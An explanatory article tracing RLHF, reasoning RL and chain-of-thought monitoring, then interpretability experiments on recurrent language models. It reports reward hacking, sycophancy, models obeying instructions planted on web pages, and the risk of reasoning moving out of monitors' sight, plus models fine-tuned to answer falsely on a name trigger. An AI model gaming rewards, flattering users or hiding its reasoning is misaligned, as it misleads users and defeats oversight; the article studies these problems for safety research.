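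The finding has held as methods have moved beyond the original pipeline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same decline in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. The RL formula also fitted those results, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) extends the theory by treating the amount of preference data and the allowed drift as separate budgets. Reward hacking also occurs in rubric-based training, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a remedy.

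### Sycophancy and the limits of human judges

Even a perfect model of people's choices would reproduce their mistakes. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. Training on such preferences can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

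Sycophancy may have sources other than preference training, and teaching a model to ignore objections wouldn't fix it. *ReCrit* (2026) studies models that receive criticism of their answers to scientific questions. Some correct a real error, while others abandon a right answer, and the two effects can cancel out in the overall score. Rewarding these changes separately raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after criticism from 38% to 51%, compared with 41% for a standard RL method.

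Labellers also take shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues called their 2019 summarising models "smart copiers" because they mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The labellers may have rewarded copying because copied text is quick to check for accuracy. The labellers preferred the models' summaries to those written by people, but not to the first three sentences of the article. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with the labellers on the best of four summaries only 46% of the time, and with one another about 60% of the time.

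Better instructions and regular contact with the labellers helped. In the 2020 project, labellers and researchers agreed on 77% of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed among themselves. But the reward model still favoured longer summaries. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the shorter version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

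Agreement also doesn't settle whose preferences count. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model reflected the preferences of a specific group, mostly labellers and researchers, not "human values" in general. Agreement doesn't help either when nobody can judge the output well, which is a problem for any system that learns from human judgement, whatever its architecture. Stiennon and colleagues suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate difficult work, which is one approach to scalable oversight.

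### A safety success or a push for capabilities?

The InstructGPT team presented RLHF as a promising way to align language models with human intent. On this reading, RLHF is the best example of safety research surviving a change of paradigm, because a method tested on Atari games became part of products that millions of people used and made them more truthful and better at following instructions.

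Critics reply that RLHF also made the products much easier to sell. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued to Christiano in a 2023 Alignment Forum thread that RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT started a race between Google and Microsoft. He compared its effect to $10 billion of extra investment in AI and estimated that it brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks.

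Christiano thought that ChatGPT owed more to a stronger underlying model and to being easy for the public to use than to RLHF. He expected that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well, and that others would have developed RLHF soon anyway. He estimated that OpenAI could have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks by not releasing ChatGPT. This is a guess about the effect of the whole product, of which RLHF was one part.

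The InstructGPT results give Habryka some support, since raters clearly preferred the RLHF models' answers to those of models trained only on example answers. They don't settle the matter, because the team didn't spend the same amount of labour on both methods. Stiennon and colleagues had wanted to make an equal-labour comparison for summaries but couldn't afford the extra examples.

Habryka also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023. Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Bing's failure would suggest that the alternatives weren't good enough for a commercial product. But Bing could search the web, so users could plant text online to provoke it.

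The two readings are compatible. Developers adopted RLHF quickly because it made their models more useful, and a safety method without that benefit would probably have spread more slowly. It is harder to say whether safety researchers needed to develop RLHF so early. Christiano had hoped it would lead to more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He later said he had expected these methods to work on models about a hundred times smaller than they required. He considered this the strongest argument that the early work had little impact, because researchers could have worked on something else while waiting for others to develop RLHF.

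## Reinforcement learning for reasoning, 2024 to the present

Developers can avoid the errors of a learned reward on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with known results or code with tests. Reinforcement learning for reasoning (reasoning RL) uses such checks to reward a model that writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. The method also gave safety researchers new material to study, since a person or another model can read the steps for signs of misbehaviour.

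### Scoring answers against one another

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company trained a model called R1-Zero. Training started from a model that had only learned to predict text, and repeated four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r, mainly for a correct final result.
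3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group.
4. Training makes every token of the better answers more likely and every token of the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in step 3 produces a number called the advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model writes four answers, one of them right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

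| Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 384 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training strongly reinforces the one correct answer. If three of the four had been correct, each would have received only +0.58, and the single wrong answer −1.73. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question, so the useful questions are those it gets right only some of the time.

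*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this group-relative scoring. The usual method at the time was to train an additional network, called a critic, to estimate the expected reward. Group-relative scoring uses the group's average reward as the estimate instead, so training takes much less compute.

During training, R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps, and nobody had to judge them individually. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% (the first version of the R1 report gave 71.0%). Its chains of thought grew much longer, and it increasingly wrote "wait" and went back over earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of this.

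DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen models exploit them in large training runs. It did use them to make its finished model, R1, more helpful and less harmful, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. This fits the decline Gao and colleagues had measured in RLHF.

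### From o1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* that a project called RLSlow produced the company's first convincing results with reinforcement learning for reasoning in mid-2023. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the first product, o1, on September 12, 2024. The model ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, and its AIME score would have placed it among the top 500 students in the United States. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called it "the new paradigm", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI debuts the “o1” series, pushing the boundaries of AI reasoning* (2024).

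A company's description of its own product is weak evidence of a paradigm change. But in January 2025 DeepSeek published a working recipe for reasoning RL, which other developers could then follow. Reasoning RL therefore became dominant between September 2024 and January 2025. No other training method has displaced it since, so it has led for about two years.

By late 2026, models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) were scoring near the maximum on some of the hardest tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI credits advances in pre-training, RL and alignment together, so this result doesn't show how much RL contributed.

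Kimi K3.1 Pro provides a cleaner comparison because Moonshot AI did not pre-train a new model for it. According to Kimi's announcement, the company used substantially more computation to post-train K3, with RL across hundreds of kinds of task. On an internal test of long programming projects, the score rose from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%.

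The developer interprets these gains as evidence that further RL gives "stable, predictable returns". That is plausible, but the internal test is the developer's own, and Moonshot also changed the attention mechanism in some layers. A five-point gain also doesn't show whether the next increase in computation will improve scores as much.

### Reading the chain of thought

In July 2025 about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper on the safety value of these written steps. The paper describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the model's action, replace it with a safer one or have someone review it.

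Such monitors had already caught misbehaviour in experiments. Models that exploited a flaw in their reward or obeyed instructions planted on a web page often wrote in their reasoning that they were doing so, in phrases such as "Let's hack". The reasoning also helped researchers notice when a model had memorised a test or worked out that it was being tested.

Developers could already prompt older models to think step by step, but that text was less trustworthy because RLHF had trained those models to make their output, including their reasoning, look helpful and harmless. In reasoning RL, the reward depends on the final answer, so training puts less pressure on the model to keep its intermediate text presentable. That text may therefore contain things the model has learned to leave out of its answers.

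Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity "fragile" because it depends on the model's reasoning passing through text and on training not distorting that text. The agenda is therefore tied to both an architecture and a training method, and a change in either could end it.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The condition about text follows from the transformer's structure. Information moves up from each layer to the next and across from earlier tokens to later ones. It can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through a token that the model writes and then reads as new input.

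If each layer counts as one step, a model with 100 layers can do about 100 steps in sequence before it has to write a token. If it writes 5,000 tokens, the longest possible sequence is about 500,000 steps. The model therefore can't do a task that needs thousands of steps in a row unless it uses the text as working memory. An LSTM wouldn't have this limit, because its hidden state carries unwritten results from each token to the next.

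Korbak and colleagues list several gaps in the argument. It proves that some information passes through the text, but not that people can understand it. They rely on pre-training for that, since a model that has learned from human writing tends to use words in the ordinary way. The text may also leave out the part of the reasoning that matters most. On easier tasks, models tend to write out their reasoning even though they don't need to, and that tendency can change. Some harmful actions may also require little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues expect that the most severe ones, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, would require a lot, but they treat this as an open question.

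For these reasons they recommend monitoring only to supplement other safety methods. They also ask developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and take them into account when deciding what to train or release. If readability fell during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model.

### How training can distort the text

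Reasoning RL can make a model's chain of thought less readable even when nobody interferes with the text. If only the final answer earns a reward, nothing rewards the model for staying readable. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. Training penalized it for drifting from a reference model, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model drifted more than how far.

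DeepSeek rewarded R1's reasoning directly to reduce language mixing. It added the share of words in the intended language to the reward, so a 200-word chain with 150 words in English would add 0.75 on an English question. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek also trained a safety reward that covered the whole response, including the reasoning, while its helpfulness reward was based only on the final answer.

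Korbak and colleagues warned about this kind of direct pressure six months later. Rewarding the model for reasoning in one language probably does little to change what it writes about. Rewarding the reasoning for looking harmless is the riskier of the two, because the text can come to look more harmless while the model's behaviour stays the same.

Pressure on the reasoning can also be indirect. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to please people may change the reasoning too. If raters can see the reasoning, it may influence their scores. But a ban on all such training would also rule out ways of shaping a model's reasoning that might make it safer. Korbak and colleagues would allow a developer to accept slightly less readable reasoning in return for a large improvement in alignment.

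Developers need a measure of monitorability to manage this trade-off. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a capable language model score legibility, meaning whether a person could follow the text, and coverage, meaning whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Both scores take little work to produce. A high score shows that the written argument is complete, but not that the model used it to reach the answer.

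*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) goes further and trains models to write more informative chains of thought. The training helped models whether or not their reasoning had become hard to monitor. The paper distinguishes three failures: the text lacks the relevant information, the text contains it in a form nobody can follow, or the text is clear but the monitor misjudges it. The first is the most serious, because even a perfect monitor couldn't recover the missing information. It is still unclear how well the gains would last through further training.

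### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Latent reasoning would remove the condition about text, because some or all of the intermediate steps stay inside the network as vectors instead of becoming words. Chivers (2026) uses the nickname "neuralese" for it in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*.

Developers have good reasons to want this. If a model has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token it writes carries at most 17 bits of information. A vector of 7,168 numbers, the size Kimi K3 uses, can hold 114,688 bits at 16 bits per number. A model may use only a fraction of that capacity, but choosing a single token still discards most of what the network has computed. Written reasoning is also slow, because the model can't generate a token until it has finished the one before.

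How much latent reasoning threatens monitoring depends on its form. A looped transformer (also called a recurrent-depth model) that runs 100 layers four times can do about 400 sequential steps before it writes something, so a very long chain of reasoning still has to pass through text. A more radical design feeds the network's output vector straight back in as the next input, with no word in between, so the number of unwritten steps has no fixed limit.

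Looping, or running the same layers repeatedly, works well in small models. *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news article, describes a 2025 Google study in which a few looped layers came close to a much deeper network on many reasoning tasks. It also reports that Geiping's 3.5-billion-parameter looped model, given enough loops, performed about as well as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model. Other companies are trying different designs. For *What Comes After Transformers?*, Lorica (2026) interviewed the head of Pathway, a company that considers written reasoning inefficient and is building models that reason without it. Its published model has only 150 million parameters.

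### GPT-6 Astra

The main evidence of latent reasoning at scale concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Two days earlier, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique would make the model show less of its reasoning. Fortune (2026) identified the technique as recurrent depth and explained that part of the reasoning would not be in natural language.

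Pachocki disputed the alarm. According to 新智元, he said that OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, have at most twice the computational depth of GPT-4. If so, Astra can do at most about twice as many sequential steps as GPT-4 between one token and the next. That increase is small compared with the thousands of tokens in a long chain of thought, so Astra would still have to write down any lengthy reasoning. Outsiders can't check the figure because OpenAI hasn't published the design.

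The reasoning text still became less useful. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, asked whether looping was responsible. He concluded that it was not, according to the Chinese version of the article published by 机器之心, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. OpenAI acknowledges in its safety report that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, but nothing ties this to the architecture. Raschka thinks a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so needs to write out less reasoning. In the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Luna needed 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody took Sol's lower token count as evidence of hidden reasoning.

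This explanation offers limited reassurance, because a model that can do more without writing leaves less for a monitor to read, whatever the reason. In a post quoted by Reece (2026) in *Astra*, Pachocki conceded that monitoring is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", for reasons that don't depend on changes of architecture. He had co-signed the position paper only 14 months earlier. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also found in the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

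Developers have at least begun to report on the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a chapter on monitorability, the kind of disclosure that Korbak and colleagues had requested. In *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, Redwood Research asks companies to also disclose an estimate of how many sequential steps their architecture allows without written text. Google DeepMind researchers had proposed the underlying measure. With this estimate, outsiders could distinguish a modest loop from a design that needs no text at all.

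Some researchers had hoped to rely much more on the chain of thought. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers how a developer could use monitoring in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. For this to work, it says, the best AI systems "have to keep looking like LLMs". The circuits research on image networks had faced a similar dependence. As a fallback, the roadmap suggests training another model to translate unwritten reasoning into text, though the developer would then need evidence that the translation was accurate.

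### How long reasoning RL might last

Jerry Tworek, who worked on reasoning RL at OpenAI, used to believe that large-scale RL was the last missing piece of general AI. In 2024 he thought general AI might arrive in 2025. He has since left OpenAI and founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, a former leader of pre-training for Google's Gemini models. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) sets out the case they made in a long interview.

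Tworek argues that developers design training tasks and tests from the same list of desired abilities, so test scores rise faster than reliability in real use, where requests are vague and conditions change. RL can't fix this, because the model stops learning when the developer releases it. Users can put new information in the prompt, but the model loses it when the conversation ends. Developers can train the model further, but this may erase older abilities. Tworek wants an architecture that keeps learning during use without forgetting.

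Anil also objects to the chain of thought itself. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and he thinks long written reasoning compensates for this lack of depth but takes a lot of time and computation. If he is right, model designers have good reason to remove the written reasoning that makes monitoring possible.

Neither founder gives a date for the end of reasoning RL, and both have a company to promote. Tworek also accepts that RL works. He argues that it won't be enough for general AI, but a method can fall short of that and still remain dominant for many years.

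The case that reinforcement learning for reasoning will last is fairly strong. Group-relative scoring requires only a model that can produce several answers and a program that can check them, so developers could apply it to a looped model or to one that keeps learning after release. RLHF moved from small game-playing networks to transformers for much the same reason. Judging by K3.1 Pro, more RL still improves a model without new pre-training. Rubrics also extend RL to tasks with no single correct answer, although they are easier to exploit than a mathematical check.

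Reasoning RL could outlast the safety research that developed around it. The reward depends only on the answer, so the method would work just as well on a model whose intermediate steps nobody can read.

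## Experiments that move interpretability tools to a different architecture

When earlier paradigms were replaced, the tasks, the data and often the researchers changed along with the architecture, so it is hard to tell which change made a tool obsolete. Since 2024, several groups have tested the effect of architecture more directly by applying interpretability tools built for transformers to recurrent language models of similar size, often trained on the same text.

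Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three such tools on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent architectures that perform about as well as transformers of equal size. A Mamba layer passes information between tokens in two ways. A short convolution mixes each token with the few before it, and a recurrent state h carries information further:

hₜ = Aₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ
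yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here x is the layer's input after the convolution and y is its output. The entries of A lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old state is kept, like the forget gate of an LSTM. The model computes A, B and C from the current input alone, so it can be trained in parallel, like Kimi K3's recurrent layers. RWKV, like those layers, uses a form of linear attention.

Neither architecture has ordinary attention weights to inspect, but both add each layer's output to a residual stream, as transformers do. All three tools work on that stream.

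### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the residual stream to make some behaviour more or less likely. To build one, Paulo and colleagues used pairs of prompts with the same two-way question, for example whether the model consents to a change in how it speaks. One prompt ends with the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the opposite answer. The vector for a given layer is

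v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

and steering replaces the activation h with h + mv, where the multiplier m usually lies between −3 and 3. If the two means were (2, 1) and (1, 3), v would be (1, −2), and a multiplier of 0.5 would add (0.5, −1).

The team compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM 3B, a transformer trained on the same dataset, and RWKV-v5 7B with Llama 2 7B. They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and "survival instinct". Steering had the strongest effect at the middle layers in every model. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and at most 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination, so the two figures don't measure the gap on any single behaviour. Steering had little or no effect on sycophancy in Mamba or BTLM.

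In the larger pair, some behaviours responded less in RWKV than in Llama, but RWKV's responses were more regular, while Llama sometimes responded less to a stronger intervention. This pair is a weaker test of architecture's effect because the two models also differed in their training data and chat training.

Recurrent models can be steered through their state as well as their activations. Paulo and colleagues had expected the state's compressed form to make steering easier. Steering through the state worked, and combining it with activation steering helped slightly, but by less than the sum of the two effects, probably because changing the activations already changes the state computed from them. In one example, the team built a state vector from two prompts, one asking for French and the other for English. They added it once to RWKV's state, just before the reply, and the model wrote its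 story about dogs in French.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens shows how a prediction develops from layer to layer. Its predecessor, the logit lens, takes the residual stream at some layer and sends it straight to the model's final step, which turns activations into next-token scores, as if the remaining layers added nothing. This often gives poor predictions, because earlier layers may encode information differently from the last one. The tuned lens therefore trains a correction for each layer l:

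prediction at layer l = final step(Mₗhₗ + bₗ)

Training sets the table Mₗ and the offset bₗ so that the early prediction comes as close as possible to the model's final one.

Paulo and colleagues trained lenses for three sizes of Mamba, from 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV. They compared these with lenses for Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text. The tuned lens beat the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.

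In Mamba's early layers, unlike those of the other models, the lens mostly read out the token the model had just received. Mamba uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, whereas the other models use separate tables. A transformer with a shared table would presumably show the same pattern, so recurrence is probably not the cause.

The idea also predates its use on transformers and drew partly on a 2016 study that read predictions from the middle layers of ResNets. These convolutional networks have shortcut connections, an early form of the residual stream, so the method has now worked on three architectures that share this feature.

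### Probing models trained to answer falsely

A model might give a false answer even though its activations contain the right one. To study this, Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose fine-tuned transformers to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". They then trained linear probes on prompts with "Alice" and tested them on prompts with "Bob".

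Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on Mamba 2.8B and BTLM, using eleven tasks. In the hardest test, they trained a probe only on Alice's easy questions and used it on Bob's hard ones. This simulates a situation where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Six kinds of probe averaged 0.71 to 0.78 across the tasks on Mamba and 0.66 to 0.75 on BTLM. (One table in the paper gives 0.52 for a BTLM probe, but its scores on the individual tasks average 0.71.) The simplest probe, which like steering uses the difference between two means, scored highest on both models.

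The scores behind these averages varied widely by task. On Mamba, all six probes scored at least 0.97 on one task, but on two arithmetic tasks they were close to guessing in both models. The team also tested whether unusual probe outputs could reveal that a model was answering a Bob question instead of an Alice one. This worked slightly less well on Mamba, with scores of 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on the other model.

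The results are good evidence that probing doesn't depend on attention. They are weaker evidence about deception, because consistent errors triggered by a single name are much simpler than deception a model might learn by itself.

In all three experiments, the team made a new vector, lens or probe for each model, so only the methods transferred. There is no reason to expect Llama's sycophancy vector to work when added to RWKV, because the entries of the two models' activations don't correspond.

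### A circuit without attention heads

Paulo and colleagues left out circuit analysis, which depends more closely on a model's parts. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used a task that Kevin Wang's group had studied in GPT-2. Each prompt names three friends and stops partway through a sentence in which two of them give something to the third, whose name the model should supply. In GPT-2, attention heads called "name movers" attend to the earlier names and copy the right one (*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, 2025). Mamba has no attention heads, but a version with 370 million parameters gets about 96% of these prompts right.

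Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran the model on a second prompt, with one name changed so that the answer was different, to find the parts involved. They copied activations from that run into the original run, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. Layers 0 and 39 mattered most. They then stopped every layer from passing relevant information between tokens and restored the layers one by one until accuracy reached about 90%. They always restored layer 39 first, but 82% of the resulting circuits did not need layer 0.

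Layer 39 stores each name at the token after it. The team averaged the activations at that position for each name. They then subtracted the average for the name in the prompt and added the average for another, much like applying a steering vector. This switched the model's preference to the new name more than 95% of the time.

Automatic tools for finding circuits also worked, after Ensign and Garriga-Alonso adapted one to track token positions. But their account of Mamba's circuit is far less complete than the one for GPT-2. They did not work out what the layers before 39 contribute, how later layers decode the answer, or why the names shift by one position.

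### Editing facts in Mamba

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba 2.8B with a Pythia transformer of the same size. They began with a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", which should lead to "basketball". In a second run they replaced Jordan with Pelé, so that the answer became "soccer". They then restored one activation from the first run and measured how much of the original answer came back:

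effect = (p_restored − p_swapped) / (p_original − p_swapped)

Each p is the probability of "basketball". If this probability is 0.8 in the original run, 0.1 after the swap and 0.45 after the restoration, the effect is 0.5.

Across 400 facts, the effect was strong at the last token of the person's or thing's name in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in GPT models.

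The team then edited facts stored in the model's weights. The method treats a weight matrix as a memory that returns a value for each key. Its simplest form uses the same correction step as Kimi K3's recurrent layers, except that a researcher applies it once, to the permanent weights.

In transformers, the edit is made in a feed-forward layer. Mamba has no separate feed-forward layers, so nobody knew whether it had an equivalent place to edit. Sharma and colleagues tried editing each of three weight matrices in every layer, using 2,000 facts, and checked whether each edit held under rewording and left related facts unchanged. Edits to all three matrices worked in a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the matrix that produces the layer's output worked best.

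They also tested whether a simple linear formula could replace the model's recall of a relation, such as the one between athletes and their sports. The formula gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

One tool carried over to Mamba only in part. In a transformer, a researcher can block the attention between two particular tokens to see whether information passes between them. Mamba mixes tokens through its convolution and state, so the team could only stop a token from influencing all later tokens. That was too imprecise to isolate the role of the last token.

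Sharma and colleagues suggest that the shared pattern comes from the task. A model that reads from left to right can't recognise a name until the name ends, and recognising it is useful from then on. They expect future left-to-right models to recall facts at the same point, whatever their architecture. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't cover text diffusion models, which don't work from left to right.

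Another tool, layer-wise relevance propagation, had to be modified before it worked reliably on Mamba. It divides a model's output score among the input words so that the shares add up to the score. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) identifies three components of Mamba where the basic method gets the total wrong. One of them multiplies two signals that both depend on the input. Suppose the signals are 2x and 3x, so the output is 6x². The basic method multiplies the gradient, 12x, by x and gets 12x², twice the correct total. Treating half of the output as a constant halves the gradient and corrects the total. The unmodified method still gives every word a score, so a user might not notice the error.

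### Matching features between architectures

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, as Olah's group found in image networks, so comparing two models unit by unit reveals little. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixed meanings. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions d from a long list:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)
ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

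ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). The first term penalises differences between h and its copy ĥ, and the second keeps most of the z values at zero. The directions are the candidate features, and researchers label them by reading the texts that activate them.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia transformer and a 130-million-parameter Mamba. Each autoencoder turned 768 numbers into 24,576 features. The team then ran both models on a million tokens and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely.

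| Where the team looked for a match | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Same Pythia model, new autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained again from a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing both the architecture and the random initialization lowered the average match between features by only 0.02 compared with changing the initialization alone. The individual neurons of the two models showed almost no similarity. A feature's match in Mamba, which has twice as many layers, usually appeared at about the same relative depth.

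Those extra layers also made the comparison slightly uneven. The search covered about 590,000 features in Mamba and about 295,000 in the second Pythia, and a larger pool gives a better chance of a high score by luck. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as single words, digits or punctuation marks. Correlations for more complex features mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.8. A feature for something like deception would presumably be complex, so the average may overstate how well the most safety-relevant features match.

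Wang and colleagues also traced how Mamba continues a repeated pattern, which induction heads do in transformers. Both architectures join each token to the one before it, store the pair and look it up later. Mamba joins them with its convolution and stores the result one position late, the same shift that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had found. The algorithm is the same in both architectures, but someone who looked for it in Mamba at the transformer's usual positions would have missed it.

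A later comparison supports the same conclusion. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) used ten million tokens and found no systematic difference between the features of a 130-million-parameter Mamba and a 70-million-parameter Pythia. The result is preliminary, and both models are very small.

### Hybrid models and text diffusion

Most recent work has moved from purely recurrent models to hybrids. The natural guess is that attention layers look up details from earlier in a text while recurrent layers do the rest. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tests the strongest version of this guess, that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval.

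*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that the full-attention layers do the lookup, but the linear attention layers help build the query that determines what the model looks for. If the same holds in Kimi K3, a researcher who reads attention patterns only in its full-attention layers could see which earlier token the model retrieved but not what led the model to retrieve it.

Text diffusion has received less attention. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to diffusion language models, a natural first step because an autoencoder needs only activations. Other methods fit less well. In their November 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues point out that many experiments judge a model by its next token, for example whether it begins a reply to a harmful request with "yes" or "no". A diffusion model has no single next token to measure.

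The survey reports "varying success" in applying interpretability tools beyond transformers. Researchers have adapted steering vectors, tuned lenses, fact editing and circuit analysis to Mamba or RWKV, and some tools to vision-language models. But descriptions of circuits in terms of attention heads don't apply to convolutional networks, and it is still unclear how recurrent states store and update information, or whether they represent more features than they have entries.

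Barez and colleagues also describe a problem within the transformer family. In a mixture-of-experts model, changing an activation in one layer can change which experts later layers select, which makes it hard to separate the direct effect of the change from the effect of using different experts. An interpretability tool can therefore become harder to use even without a change of paradigm.

### Do different models converge?

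If all capable models came to represent the world in the same way, findings about one would be much more likely to apply to the next. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They compare images and texts to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all that the prisoners see of real objects. Both kinds of data come from the same world, so models trained on either should come to represent that world. They expect larger models to converge more, because fewer representations suit many tasks than suit only a few, and a larger model is more likely to find one that suits many.

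The main measure of similarity between two models is how much their nearest neighbours overlap. For a photograph and its caption, it compares the ten photographs that an image model places closest to the photograph with the ten captions that a language model places closest to the caption. If three of those captions belong to three of those photographs, the score is 0.3. The scores are then averaged over the whole collection. Among 78 image models with different architectures and training, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other. Language models that predicted text better agreed more closely with image models, even when the image models had never been trained on text.

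*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of this trend comes from how similarity is measured. Some popular measures give unrelated representations a positive score that grows with the number of dimensions, so larger models look more alike by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which rises by chance as the number of pairs grows. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

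To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that photographs no longer matched their captions, recomputed the scores many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. Most of the convergence then disappeared on global measures, which compare the whole arrangement of items. The models still agreed on which items were close neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) extends the distinction between relations and distances to the global arrangement.

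*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that correlation can't settle what a representation is about. For example, a pattern that responds to horses, and also to cows seen in poor light, might represent horses imperfectly or represent a mixed category correctly. This question would remain open even if two models matched on every neighbour. The paper suggests studying how a model uses its representations in a task, which is closer to what the editing and name-swapping experiments did.

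Barez and colleagues find more support for a weak form of universality, in which models learn similar algorithms, than for a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge. Mamba's induction circuit fits the weak form, since it carries out the same steps as a transformer's with different parts. If only the weak form holds, researchers can reuse their methods and know what to look for, but they can't carry a probe or a catalogue of features from one model to another.

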